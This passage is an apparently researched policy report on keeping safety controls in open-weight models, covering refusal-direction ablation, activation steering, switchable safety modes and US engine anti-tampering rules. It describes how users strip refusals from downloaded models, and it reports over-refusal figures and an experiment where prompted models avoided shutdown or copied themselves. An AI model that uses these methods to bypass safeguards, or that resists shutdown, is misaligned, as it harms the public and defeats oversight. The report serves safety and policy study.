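# Keeping safety controls in place when users hold the weights of an AI model

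## How a downloaded model refuses, and how its user can change that

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and change. Companies that release such models for conversation usually train them to refuse certain requests, such as for help with a weapon or a fraud. The tendency to refuse is stored in the weights, so a user who downloads them can alter it. A developer who wants this safeguard to last, or a regulator who wants to require that it does, has to start from what users can do to a model once they have it.

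This issue has become more pressing as open models have improved. In October 2026, the top eight models on the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, were all closed, but open models were only a few months behind, according to a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

### Hosted and downloaded models

A hosted model stays on its provider's computers. People use it through a website, an app or a programming interface, and every request passes through systems the provider controls. *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on protecting open-weight models, notes that the provider can therefore filter incoming requests, limit their rate, monitor use and revoke access. For example, Anthropic screens queries to its closed models for signs of hacking or biological-weapons work and can shut down accounts, according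 to *Media Monitor*.

A downloaded model runs on hardware its user chooses and sends no requests back to the developer, who therefore cannot filter them, log them or cut the user off. A firm that runs an open-weight model as a service can add filters, but it chooses whether to do so, and a user who dislikes them can run the model independently. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how well safeguards survive modification, concludes that protections that depend on supervising later changes suit companies that keep control of their models, while an open-weight model carries only the protections its developer built in before release.

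The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, as summarized in IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, also notes that misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and trace. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that access to the weights allows more open research and testing. Nearly everything researchers know about how refusal works inside a model comes from models they could download and examine.

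### Weights, activations and refusal training

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. It turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vector through a stack of layers. The weights are the numbers that determine what each layer does. A typical model has billions of weights, which are set during training and stay the same from one conversation to the next. Activations are the numbers the model computes from a particular text using those weights. They differ for every text and exist only while the model runs. Anyone who runs a downloaded model on their own machine can inspect and change the activations at every step.

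A layer does not replace the vector that it receives. It reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in, so that a running total travels from the bottom of the stack to the top. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Writing x for the vector that enters a layer, what leaves the layer is

x + (what the layer computes from x).

One part of each layer also draws on the vectors of earlier tokens, so the beginning of a request can affect how the model responds to the end. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, and repeats the process.

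After its main training on huge quantities of text, a model mostly continues whatever text it is given. Developers then train it further on examples of good replies. As part of this stage, called refusal training, they pair harmful requests with refusals and adjust the weights until a refusal becomes the more likely reply. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) compared the published stages of one small open model, a version of OLMo 2 with a billion weights. The base version refused little, while all four later versions refused nearly all of the harmful requests in the test. Refusal may not be entirely new at this stage, however. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) cite 2024 work by Kissane and colleagues in which base models already refused a good deal. They take this to suggest that later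 training amplifies mechanisms already present in the base model.

Either way, refusal training makes small changes to a great many weights rather than adding a separate checking program that a user could find and delete. The result is easier to isolate than this might suggest.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models from five families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion weights. For each model, they subtracted the average activation over a set of harmless instructions from the average over a set of harmful ones. This simple calculation gives a vector, and the direction of that vector is the refusal direction.

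When the team added the direction to the activations, models began to refuse harmless instructions that they normally answered. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. When the team removed the direction, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions refused far fewer and produced unsafe answers. Together, the tests show that the direction is enough to cause refusal and that refusal depends on it. The team checked replies for stock refusal phrases and used a separate classifier to detect harmful content, because a reply can lack "I'm sorry" and still be harmless.

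An invented model whose activations consist of only two numbers can show what adding and removing a direction mean. Its average activation is (10, 5) for harmful requests and (7, 1) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, is (0.6, 0.8).

Adding (3, 4) to the typical harmless request, (7, 1), gives (10, 5), which is the same point as the typical harmful request. The model now refuses the harmless request.

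To remove the direction, a user measures how far an activation extends along it and subtracts that much of it. The point (10, 5) extends 10 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 10 units along the direction, and subtracting 10 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6, 8) leaves (4, −3). The point (7, 1) extends 7 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 5 units, and subtracting (3, 4) also leaves (4, −3). The two averages are now the same point, so the rest of the model can no longer respond to them differently. In a real model the vector has thousands of numbers (2,048 in the small one that Labunets studied), and removing one direction leaves all the others unchanged, so the model can still give a sensible answer.

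This operation is usually called refusal-direction ablation, popularly shortened to abliteration. Its side effects in the 2024 experiments were small. Llama 3 70B scored 79.9 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, before the change and 79.8 per cent after it. Scores fell consistently on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by 2.3 points in that model. Arditi and colleagues suggest that this is because its questions on stereotypes and conspiracies are close to what models learn to refuse. They estimate that the computing for a model of that size costs less than five dollars.

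The result has largely held up. In a replication in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), removing the direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 68 to 20 per cent, while refusals of harmless requests stayed at zero. Arditi and colleagues described their work as closer to an existence proof than to a careful study of how best to find such directions. They warned that it might not apply to larger or later models, and did not settle what the direction represents, which could be something like "harm" or "danger".

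### One direction or several

Most criticism of the 2024 paper concerns the word "single" in its title. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for any direction with the right effects instead of comparing averages. They found cones of such directions, with up to five dimensions, in the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. A cone is the set of all mixtures of a few basic directions in non-negative amounts. Almost any mixture can control refusal, although the weakest ones lose much of their effect as the number of dimensions grows.

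Mixtures of directions might all act on the same mechanism, so the team also looked for directions that are independent of one another. Perpendicular directions were not always independent, because removing one early in the model could still weaken the other in later layers, after the layers in between had mixed them. The team therefore required that removing one direction leave the other's presence in the activations unchanged at every layer. Several refusal directions nearly met this condition. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of them together suppressed refusal better than removing the standard direction did.

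Most of this evidence suggests that a user can suppress refusal without targeting every direction involved. Many of the directions in a cone are enough on their own, so a bigger cone gives the user more to choose from.

Joad and colleagues also studied refusals that have little to do with safety, such as declining an incomplete question or a task beyond the model's abilities. They derived directions for 11 categories of refusal in three models of roughly 7 to 9 billion weights. The directions differed clearly, yet adding any of them had much the same effect. In Gemma 2 9B, each one pushed refusals above 90 per cent, both for requests that deserved refusal and for harmless ones. The manner of refusal varied, from legal warnings to terse confusion. The effect of removing a single category's direction depended more on the category and the model, undoing anywhere from none to 73.5 per cent of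 refusals. Removing a direction derived from all 11 categories together undid between 69.5 and 87.1 per cent. These results are consistent with the directions sharing a common core, with additions specific to each category.

The newest experiment goes some way to settling the dispute. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) tested how many dimensions are needed to induce and suppress refusal reliably while keeping replies coherent. For refusals that come from safety training, one dimension was enough, and different methods of deriving it gave different directions that worked about equally well, so the two sides can both be right about these refusals. When a model was instructed to refuse everything, including a question about nuclear fusion, even five dimensions were too few. Removal had little effect in Llama 3.1 8B and made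 Qwen 2.5 3B's replies incoherent. Both models are small, and nobody yet knows why the two kinds of refusal differ.

Labunets suggests that safety refusals bunch together in this way because those in training data tend to open with the same words, so each example pushes the activations in much the same direction. In the small OLMo model, 60 harmful requests produced shifts with a "stable rank" of only about 1 to 3. Stable rank is roughly the number of directions that carry most of the variation.

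Recognising harm and refusing may be separate steps. *Minionese* (2026) summarises 2025 work by Zhao and colleagues, who found one direction for harmfulness where the model processes the request and another for refusal just after it. The harmfulness signal could persist even when a manipulative prompt had suppressed the refusal. *HARC* (2026) reports that in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B the two directions are closely aligned in the middle layers and differ most in the late layers. Models also differ in what triggers refusal. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) compares four models. Two refuse in response to a harm signal, though the evidence for one of them is only a correlation. A third responds to moral content more broadly, and the trigger for the fourth is unclear.

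Brugere and colleagues object that earlier defences train a model to keep refusing after the loss of one estimated direction, so the protection depends on that estimate. A user can derive another direction from different requests or a different part of the model. Passing a test against a single direction is therefore weak evidence of tamper resistance, meaning a safeguard's ability to survive changes that leave the model useful. Counting all refusals is no better, since a model may still decline unanswerable questions after it has stopped declining dangerous ones. The separate harmfulness signal is more encouraging, because a defence can build on it as well as on refusal.

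### Four ways to weaken safeguards

Ablation is only one way a user can change how a model refuses. The methods differ in how easily the user can undo them and in what the user can share with others.

| What the user does | What changes | Way back | What others can receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes a supplied setting | A value or instruction that came with the model | Restore the old value | The new value, which each recipient must apply |
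| Intervenes on activations | The residual stream, while the model runs | Switch the intervention off | The vector and a program that applies it |
| Edits the weights | The stored file | Reload an original copy | A changed model, ready to run |
| Trains the model further | The stored file, or a small add-on to it | Reload an original copy, or detach the add-on | The retrained model, or the add-on |

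The most familiar setting supplied with a model is the system prompt, a standing instruction that the software places ahead of each conversation. Some developers write safety rules into it. Arditi and colleagues tested models with edited weights both with and without their default prompts, since anyone who holds the weights can leave the prompt out. The edited Llama 2 7B complied with 22.6 per cent of harmful requests with its prompt and 79.9 per cent without it. For the edited Qwen 7B, the figures were 79.2 and 74.8 per cent, so its prompt did not reduce compliance. A setting can also be a number, such as the steering strength that multiplies a vector supplied by the developer.

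Arditi and colleagues show that a suitable change to the weights has exactly the same effect as removing the direction while the model runs. The two methods still differ in ways that matter to a regulator. Removing the direction at run time requires special software on every machine that does it and leaves the original file intact. An edited file behaves the same way for everyone who loads it, including people who don't know it was changed, and they can't recover the original from the edited file alone. In the two-dimensional example, (10, 5) and (7, 1) both become (4, −3), so the starting point can't be worked out from the result.

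Further training needs more computing and some data, but it is the only method that can happen by accident. Hossain and colleagues distinguish malicious tampering from accidental tampering, in which someone adapts a model to a harmless purpose and weakens its refusals in the process. Further training can also add skills, whereas removing refusal only exposes what the model can already do. OpenAI treated training that adds skills as the worst case for its open-weight model, gpt-oss. In *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (August 2025), it reported training the model to be as capable as possible in biology and in cyberattack exercises, to see what a determined user might get out of it.

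A user who has kept the original model, or can find a copy, can undo any of these changes by switching back to it. The developer cannot undo them, and a person who releases an edited or retrained model cannot undo the changes in copies that others already have.

Engine makers faced a similar problem long before language models existed. A manufacturer shows that an engine design meets the emission limits, receives a certificate, and sells engines that match the design. The buyer may then want more power, lower fuel bills or a cheaper repair, and can turn an adjusting screw, reprogram the engine's computer or remove the catalytic converter in a private garage. The certificate describes the engine only as it left the factory. US regulators have had to decide which later adjustments the manufacturer should have anticipated and which to treat as the owner's or the workshop's offence, and they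 have done this long enough to leave a record of what worked. The comparison is limited because a mechanic has to alter engines one at a time, while one person can alter a model once and let thousands of others download the result.

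## How adjustable safety controls work inside a model

An adjustable safety control is a setting that a developer supplies with a model so that users can make the model's safety behaviour stricter or looser.

### Why developers want safety to be adjustable

One reason to make safety controls adjustable is over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. *Refusal Tokens* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) reports that the chat version of Llama 2 refused so many questions that it was less useful than it could have been, most likely because its training data contained too many refusals. A developer can retrain with fewer refusals and see whether the balance improves, but each attempt costs money and no single balance suits everyone. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of medical advice, which can be harmful in some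 settings but is what a medical chatbot is for.

Professional users are a harder case. *PALETTE* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about an isolate of Nipah virus, which could be a security risk coming from a layperson but is ordinary work for a vaccine researcher developing a diagnostic test. Refusing the researcher is not over-refusal, because the question does break the general rules. Making the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones would therefore not help. The model has to allow the question for that researcher without changing the rules for everyone else.

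The same team tested Llama 2 7B against the written policies of particular organisations. A game studio wanted threats and slurs for its dialogue, but the model answered only 46 per cent of the requests that the studio's policy allowed. A publisher for Arab readers wanted the model to refuse topics such as pork and alcohol, but the model refused only 34.5 per cent of the requests that the publisher's policy ruled out.

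### The steering formula

Most of the designs below change activations while the model runs, a technique known as activation steering. The basic operation is

new activation = old activation + strength × vector.

The old activation is the residual stream at a given layer and token. The steering vector is a list of numbers of the same length, and it points from one behaviour towards another. *AlphaSteer* (2025) computes its refusal vector in nearly the same way as the refusal direction, but compares requests the model refused with ones it answered, instead of harmful requests with harmless ones. The steering strength is a single number. At zero, the model behaves as usual. A positive strength pushes it towards refusal, and a negative one pushes it away. Steering leaves the weights unchanged, but every later layer works from the new activation.

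In the invented model with two-number activations, adding the vector (3, 4) at a strength of 1 moves the typical harmless request from (7, 1) to the harmful one's position, (10, 5). A strength of 0.5 moves it halfway, to (8.5, 3), and a strength of −1 moves the harmful request to (7, 1). A strength of 3 moves the harmless request to (16, 13), which is 20 units along the refusal direction, compared with 10 for a typical harmful request. The later layers rarely received similar activations in training. This roughly illustrates why, as Lee and colleagues note, too much strength can make replies incoherent while too little may have no effect.

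### One strength for every request

The simplest design adds the same vector to the model's activations on every prompt. Lee and colleagues found that adding a refusal vector this way increases refusals of harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. For example, a small Qwen 1.5 model declined to name two countries that use the euro.

D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, tested the effect of increasing the steering strength in three models that take images as well as text. (Their version of the formula also multiplies the vector by how far the activation already extends along it.) As strength rose, Qwen3-VL 8B and InternVL 3.5 8B refused more unsafe images but also more safe ones. Gemma 3 4B refused fewer safe images, but by a strength of 2 its safety was already getting worse. Scores on MMMU-Pro, a visual reasoning exam, fell at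 higher strengths, at first because the models refused harmless questions and then, at still higher strengths, because they became less capable in general. The choice of layer also matters. At a strength of 1, steering at one badly suited layer made Gemma 3 refuse 96.4 per cent of safe images.

Developers also steer models for reasons unrelated to safety, and this can weaken refusal by accident. Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, tested two such uses on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B. One vector made the models more willing to answer harmless requests, and the other made them reply in JSON, a format that other software can read. Both worked. Gemma's refusals of harmless requests, for example, fell from 18 to 1 per cent, and its valid JSON replies rose from 69 to 81 per cent. But steering Llama 3 to be more willing also raised its compliance with 400 harmful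 requests from 2 to 38.5 per cent, perhaps unsurprisingly, since the willingness vector is a refusal vector with its sign reversed. The JSON vector was meant to change only the format of replies, yet it raised Llama 2's compliance with harmful requests from zero to 11.5 per cent.

The two-number model shows how this can happen. Suppose the vector for JSON is (1, −2). Adding it moves every activation 1 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.8 = −1 unit along the refusal direction, or one unit away from refusal. A blatantly harmful request at 10 units still looks harmful at 9, but a disguised one that was just over the threshold for refusal may now fall below it. In the experiments, steering made disguised requests more effective. Against Llama 2, an automated method of rewording harmful requests succeeded 77 per cent of the time without steering, 88.75 per cent with JSON steering and 95 per cent with steering for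 willingness. Xiong and colleagues also found that steering changes the first few tokens of a reply most. A model usually commits itself to refusing or answering in those tokens, and a reply that has to start with JSON's opening curly bracket can't start with an apology.

The tests used small models from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may be more robust. But the attacker could not change the steering at all, so the problem affects hosted models too. In what the team calls a preliminary study, adding harmful prompts to the examples used to build the vector reduced the damage. The team advises developers to repeat safety tests whenever they change the vector, its strength or its place in the model.

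### Steering only some requests

Lee and colleagues dealt with over-refusal by adding a switch to the formula:

new activation = old activation + switch × strength × vector.

The switch is either 1 or 0. To set it, the software compares the activation with a second vector, the condition vector, which represents a type of request such as hate speech. If the match passes a threshold, the software sets the switch to 1 and adds the refusal vector; otherwise, the model runs as usual.

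The team tested seven models on 450 harmful and 500 harmless requests. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 45.8 to 90.7 per cent in Qwen 1.5 and from 19.3 to 83.3 per cent in Hermes 2 Pro, a version of Llama 3 that refuses few requests by default. Refusals of harmless requests rose only from 0 to 2.2 per cent in Qwen and from 1.0 to 2.4 per cent in Hermes. For comparison, Llama 3.1 8B, with its developer's own safety training, refused 76.2 per cent of the harmful requests and 2 per cent of the harmless ones. The test probably favoured the method, because the team built its condition vector from prompts in the same 45 categories of harm that the test covers.

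A developer can also combine conditions in a rule such as "if the request is about hate speech or legal advice, refuse", or reverse the comparison so that a health assistant refuses everything except health questions. Reversed rules worked better for subjects that are far from the others in meaning. The natural way to loosen or tighten the safeguard is to move the threshold. Lee and colleagues demonstrated this design but chose one threshold per model by automated search, so they did not measure how much over-refusal increases as the safeguard gets stricter.

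### Setting the strength by predicted risk

A switch treats a borderline request as either entirely safe or entirely dangerous. Park, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Misses Visual Risk*, replace it with a risk score between 0 and 1:

new activation = old activation + risk × (typical refusal − old activation).

The risk score sets how far steering moves the model's activation toward that of a typical refusal. At 0 the activation doesn't change, at 0.5 it moves halfway, and at 1 it moves all the way. To find the score, the model writes a short description of the image in the request. The software then adds that description and a safety instruction to the question, and measures how closely the start of the model's reply resembles a refusal. The model then answers the original question, with steering only on the first three tokens.

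In LLaVA-1.5 7B, this cut the success rate of one set of harmful image questions from 47.2 to 7.6 per cent, and that of a set that hides harmful text inside images from 59.3 to 2.8 per cent. The model's score on MM-Vet, a general test of visual skills, stayed at 30.5. Using the description and safety instruction without the risk score was about as safe, but the MM-Vet score dropped to 28.6, so the risk score mainly helps preserve the model's usefulness. Even with the risk score, two of the other models lost about two points on MM-Vet.

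D'Incà and colleagues instead set the steering strength according to where each activation lies. Their method adds nothing to an activation that points away from refusal. It pushes any other activation further towards refusal, by no more than the distance to the nearer of two averages, one for requests the model accepts and one for those it refuses. Images of any kind, safe or not, also moved activations towards refusal, so the researchers subtracted the average activation for a set of plain, randomly coloured images. Without that correction, Molmo2 8B refused 99.2 per cent of safe images. The table gives their results with the full method, in per cent, before and after steering.

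| Model | Unsafe images refused | Safe images refused | Score on MMMU, a general exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2 to 43.3 | 0.1 to 1.3 | 39.8 to 39.8 |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2 to 68.1 | 0.1 to 7.3 | 50.1 to 50.1 |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 11.2 to 70.4 | 0.5 to 10.3 | 51.3 to 51.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2 to 78.5 | 0.1 to 2.2 | 50.8 to 50.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9 to 51.1 | 0.1 to 0.6 | 50.8 to 38.2 |

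Qwen3.5, in the last row, has the least over-refusal of the five models on safe images, yet it lost a quarter of its exam score. D'Incà and colleagues attribute this loss to "modest over-refusal", but "modest" seems too mild for a drop that large. A developer who tested only the safe images would have missed it.

### Tokens that select a mode

A developer can also train the control into the model. Jain and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to begin every reply with one of two special tokens, one for refusals and one for answers. The model first assigns a probability to the refusal token. If that probability exceeds a threshold the user chooses, the software inserts the token, so a lower threshold makes the model refuse more often.

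With no threshold set, the model refused 99.5 per cent of unsafe requests in the test and 13.3 per cent of harmless requests written to resemble ones it should refuse. A threshold of 0.1 raised these figures to 100 and 22.8 per cent. For safety alone, the gain was too small to justify the extra refusals of harmless requests, but refusals of other kinds of request, such as questions about things the model cannot know, rose by more. Using separate tokens for five categories of refusal worked better. When the team applied the threshold to only two categories, refusals in them rose from about 85 to 90 per cent and from about 86 to 94 per cent, while refusals of harmless requests rose only from 11.6 to 11.9 per cent. The token does not completely determine the reply, since 46 of the 323 replies that began with the answer token were refusals.

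Si, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training*, trained three modes into Qwen3 8B. The model gives helpful and lawful answers in one mode, refuses in another, and responds unfiltered in the third, which is for a company's own staff to use in testing. A random string in the system prompt selects the mode. To make the training data, the team had the original model write all three kinds of reply to each prompt, then trained it to produce whichever kind matched the string.

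Across five English test sets, the helpful mode gave safe and constructive replies 95.8 per cent of the time and unsafe ones 0.6 per cent of the time. The refusing mode refused 88.6 per cent of requests and gave no unsafe replies. The unfiltered mode gave unsafe replies 67.8 per cent of the time, and many of its safe replies were to harmless questions. One version of the model scored 97.5 for safety in English with the right string, 90.8 with a random string and 94.0 with no system prompt, compared with 78.3 for the original Qwen3 8B. A person who guesses the string wrong therefore gets a fairly safe model, not the unfiltered one.

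### Relaxing refusal for authorised users

Tan and colleagues built Palette for users like the vaccine researcher, who needs the model to answer requests on a sensitive subject that it would otherwise refuse. For each sensitive subject, the provider trains a small add-on to the model, called an adapter. The adapter is trained to shift the model's activations away from refusal when a request falls within that subject and to reproduce the original activations for everything else. Because each adapter is meant to have no effect outside its subject, a provider can add several together for a customer who needs access to more than one subject.

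Tan and colleagues tested Palette on four text models from the Llama and Qwen families and on one Qwen model that handles images. With the chemistry adapter, Llama 3.1 8B's refusals of expert chemistry questions fell from 96.4 to 7.2 per cent. Its refusals on cybersecurity stayed at about 98 per cent, and its score on general ability hardly changed. The adapter also had an unintended effect on biology, a related subject, where refusals fell from 93.3 to 75.2 per cent. For comparison, Tan and colleagues set up Lee and colleagues' conditional steering for the same task, and it reduced biology refusals much further, to 46.1 per cent.

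Palette counted refusals by looking for stock phrases, which can mislead, but it also checked whether the answers were correct. Averaged over three subjects, the model with the matching adapter answered 54 per cent of questions correctly. On subjects outside the authorisation, it answered 7 per cent correctly, compared with 41 per cent under conditional steering. Leakage got worse when the training data left out a subject close to the authorised one, so a provider has to identify neighbouring subjects in advance.

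### Who holds the control

Nearly all of these controls can reduce refusals as well as increase them. Lee and colleagues removed refusals from chosen categories by reversing the sign of the vector. Anyone who can lower Jain and colleagues' threshold can also raise it, and anyone who can use the system prompt to select the refusing mode in Si and colleagues' model can also select the unfiltered one.

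This is manageable on a hosted model, because the provider decides who may change the controls. Si and colleagues keep their strings on the server, where users can't see them. Jain and colleagues write that people who reach a model through a programming interface should not have access to the answer token. In Tan and colleagues' design, the provider keeps the adapters on its own machines and loads them after checking a customer's credentials. They assume that this check works, and describe authorisation as "a challenging and open question".

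When a model's weights are open, developers have nowhere secure to put a check on who is using it. The software that checks whether the user is a vaccine researcher runs on the user's own machine, so a user who isn't one can remove the check.

*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, January 2026) turns this difficulty into a general argument about steerability, which is how reliably someone can shift a model's behaviour. Safety requires that developers can steer a model well, so that it stops or refuses when they want it to, while security requires that attackers cannot steer it. But once the weights are public, attackers have the same methods as developers, so a model that is easy for developers to steer is also easy for attackers to steer.

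Hoscilowicz's experiment supports only part of this. It tested Qwen3 models on 76 scenarios that invite behaviour such as avoiding shutdown or copying themselves. A short instruction at the end of the prompt either encouraged such behaviour or forbade it. The 30-billion-weight version trained to follow instructions showed the behaviour in 81.7 per cent of scenarios with the first instruction and 2.8 per cent with the second. The version without that training responded less to both instructions, at 60.0 and 25.4 per cent. So the training that made the model more obedient to a restraining instruction also made it more obedient to a harmful one, as the argument predicts. However, these were ordinary prompts, which a customer of a hosted model could also write. The model had no mechanism for telling an authorised instruction from an unauthorised one, so the experiment can't show that such a mechanism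 is impossible.

The other designs are a better test because Si and colleagues' strings and Palette's adapters do separate the two kinds of steering in tests so far. But that separation depends on users reaching the model only through a server. A developer could try to keep some of it by publishing the weights while withholding the adapters or the string for the unfiltered mode. Si and colleagues tested wrong and missing strings, but not whether someone who can examine the weights could find the right one. Such a person would not need the string anyway, because they could ablate the model's ordinary refusals, which neither design is meant to prevent.

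The argument therefore holds for these designs. Hoscilowicz concludes that withholding the weights is the only widely deployed way to keep a model steerable for its developers but less steerable for attackers. Encryption could in principle let people run a model without being able to read or edit it, but this is still orders of magnitude too slow for large models. The remaining proposals change the weights, either to remove dangerous knowledge or to make retraining backfire, so they are not adjustable controls.

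Supplying a control doesn't necessarily make an open-weight model much more dangerous, because a determined user could already remove refusal without one. The control does reduce the skill required, since moving a slider is easier than editing weights. An unfiltered mode is worse, because the developer has to train it in. Si and colleagues trained theirs on nearly 11,000 unfiltered replies in English alone, and anyone who received the weights would receive the results of that training.

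So far the question is mostly hypothetical. The six teams added their designs to models that others had already released, and none describes a developer shipping a model with one built in. Lee and colleagues published an open-source toolkit, which a firm hosting an open-weight model could apply. The system prompt is the safety setting that downloaded models commonly have. As Jain and colleagues point out, tokens that switch modes are already used for other purposes, such as turning extended reasoning on and off. A developer who wanted a safety version would therefore not have to invent much.

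Developers who supply a control can choose where its range ends. The two risk-based methods only push towards refusal, so their loosest setting is the model as it was before steering. The design with an unfiltered mode lets users make the model much less safe than that. A user with the weights can get past either limit, but only with the risk-based methods do they have to tamper to make the model less safe than it ordinarily is. US regulators make a similar distinction for engines, which must meet legal limits at every setting the owner can select.

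## Deciding which controls a user can practically change

In the United States, a manufacturer generally may not sell a new engine without a certificate of conformity from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The manufacturer applies for a certificate for each family of similar engines and each model year. The application describes the configurations it plans to build, and the certificate covers only engines that match the application. EPA may test engines before it issues the certificate and may later ask for more from the production line. Selling an engine without a certificate can bring a civil penalty of up to $44,539, at 2016 rates. If a manufacturer deliberately relied on incorrect information, EPA can void its certificate, which makes every engine already sold under it uncertified. These provisions are in *General Compliance Provisions for Highway, Stationary, and Nonroad Programs*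 (2008) in eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

An engine that is clean when it leaves the factory can pollute heavily once its owner turns a screw. Under section 1068.50 of the same regulations (40 CFR 1068.50), an engine therefore gets a certificate only if it meets the standard at every setting in its practically adjustable range, meaning every setting that someone can reach with available tools within stated limits of time and cost. The section dates from a January 2023 rule on heavy-duty trucks, in which EPA (2023) also amended the regulations for several other kinds of engine and vehicle. DieselNet (2022) reported that one aim of the rule was to make engines harder to tamper with by limiting access to their electronic pollution controls.

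### How the engine test works

The manufacturer first lists the engine's operating parameters, which are features whose design lets someone adjust them to affect how the engine performs. The bolts that hold an engine together do not count because, although a mechanic can loosen them, they are not there to adjust performance. All programmable settings that a user cannot directly select count together as one parameter.

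The manufacturer then works out which of these parameters someone could change in practice. For physical adjustments, the limits depend on the engine's power.

| Engine power | Who makes the change | Tools | Time limit | Limit on cost of parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 kW (about 40 horsepower) | A typical user | Screwdrivers, wrenches, drills and similar | 15 minutes | $30 |
| 30 to 560 kW | A qualified mechanic | The same, plus hand tools and supplies on sale in shops or online | 60 minutes | $60 |
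| Above 560 kW | A qualified mechanic | Any available tools and supplies | 60 minutes | None |

An adjustment that exceeds either limit is outside the range. The cost limits, which are in 2020 dollars and rise with inflation, exclude labour and tools. The time limits exclude shopping and testing. Some methods, such as removing the cylinder head, drilling through a cap or making a special tool, don't count however quick they are. But if a special tool for a medium-sized engine goes on sale online, it becomes an ordinary tool, so an adjustment that was outside the range can come within it even though the engine hasn't changed.

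This approach is decades old. A similar rule for motor vehicles, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Adjustable parameters*, sets the limits at half an hour or $20 in 1978 dollars. Its examples of adequate barriers include recessing a screw and sealing it with lead, and coating a circuit board in epoxy resin.

The test for software is much stricter and has no limit on time or cost. A programmable setting is practically adjustable if an experienced mechanic can change it with any available tool, including devices that alter computer code. The exception is for manufacturers that protect the engine's control computer with a password or encryption and have adequate protections against other people distributing and using the passwords or keys.

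Once a parameter counts, the manufacturer must determine its range. The range includes every operating mode that a user can select or easily reach. An engine with an economy mode and a high-power mode, for example, must meet the standard in both, even if it leaves the factory in economy mode.

If the manufacturer sells software that an independent mechanic could use to reprogram the engine, every setting available through that software is also in the range. A tool that only reads fault codes would not widen the range, but one that can rewrite emission settings would. This could put makers of farm machinery under conflicting pressures. The password exception gives them a reason to lock owners out, but in February 2026, according to an EPA fact sheet, the agency told makers of farm and other off-road diesel equipment that the Clean Air Act does not justify keeping repair tools or software from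 owners.

A parameter does not count if changing it can affect emissions only by making the engine run so badly that operators will notice. An owner who notices the engine running badly and gains nothing from the change has good reason to reverse it.

Finally, EPA can revise its view of the range. It may buy engines and inspect them, using code-altering devices if necessary. If it learns from engines in use that people can adjust a parameter the manufacturer thought was out of reach, it can apply that finding when it certifies a later model year. Under the eCFR text, if the manufacturer's own manuals explain how to make a routine adjustment, EPA concludes that owners are likely to make it. If the manufacturer failed to list a parameter, EPA may also require it to treat that parameter as a defect. A separate ban on tampering still makes it illegal for an owner to change a control outside the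 range.

### The 2027 start date and the July 2026 proposal

Section 1068.50 applies from model year 2027 and is optional for earlier years. Manufacturers could start building engines for that model year as early as 2 January 2026, so the tests may already apply to some engines on sale.

On 14 July 2026, EPA published a proposal to loosen several of the 2023 rules for trucks. EPA's *Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties* (2026) lists six parts of the regulations that the proposal would amend. Part 1068 is not among them, so the tests and their start date should remain unchanged. However, regulations for specific engine types override part 1068 where they differ, and the proposal would amend several of those regulations, including the part on truck engines. Clark (2026), in *What fleets need to know about EPA’s proposed 2027 NOx rule changes*, reported that the proposal was still under EPA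 review in mid-November.

The proposal would also weaken one of the safeguards the section relies on. Many diesel engines use a fluid to remove nitrogen oxides from their exhaust, and the owner has to keep refilling the tank. Section 1068.50 treats the fluid level as an adjustable parameter because an owner can let the tank run dry. To prevent this, engines lose power or limit the vehicle's speed when the fluid runs out or is of poor quality. EPA wants to replace these penalties with warning lights and sounds in new engines, because faults in the fluid system have caused sudden slowdowns and shutdowns for truckers and farmers. California's air regulator, CARB, objects in *Comments of the California Air Resources Board* (2026) that operators could then fill the tank with water. CARB estimates that running without the fluid could raise a vehicle's nitrogen oxide emissions roughly a hundredfold.

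The nearest equivalent in a language model is a system prompt containing safety rules, which a user can simply leave out.

### Applying the test to an invented model

Suppose a developer releases an open-weight model with three safeguards. The developer has trained the model to refuse harmful requests. The release also includes a steering vector for refusal, stored in a separate file, which the accompanying software applies. A menu offers four safety levels, each with a different steering strength, and the default is Standard.

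Suppose also that a regulator requires such models to refuse at least 90 per cent of a fixed set of harmful requests. All the figures in this example are invented.

| State of the model | Steering strength | Harmful requests refused (%) | How a user gets there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1.5 | 99 | Menu |
| Standard (default) | 1 | 96 | Menu |
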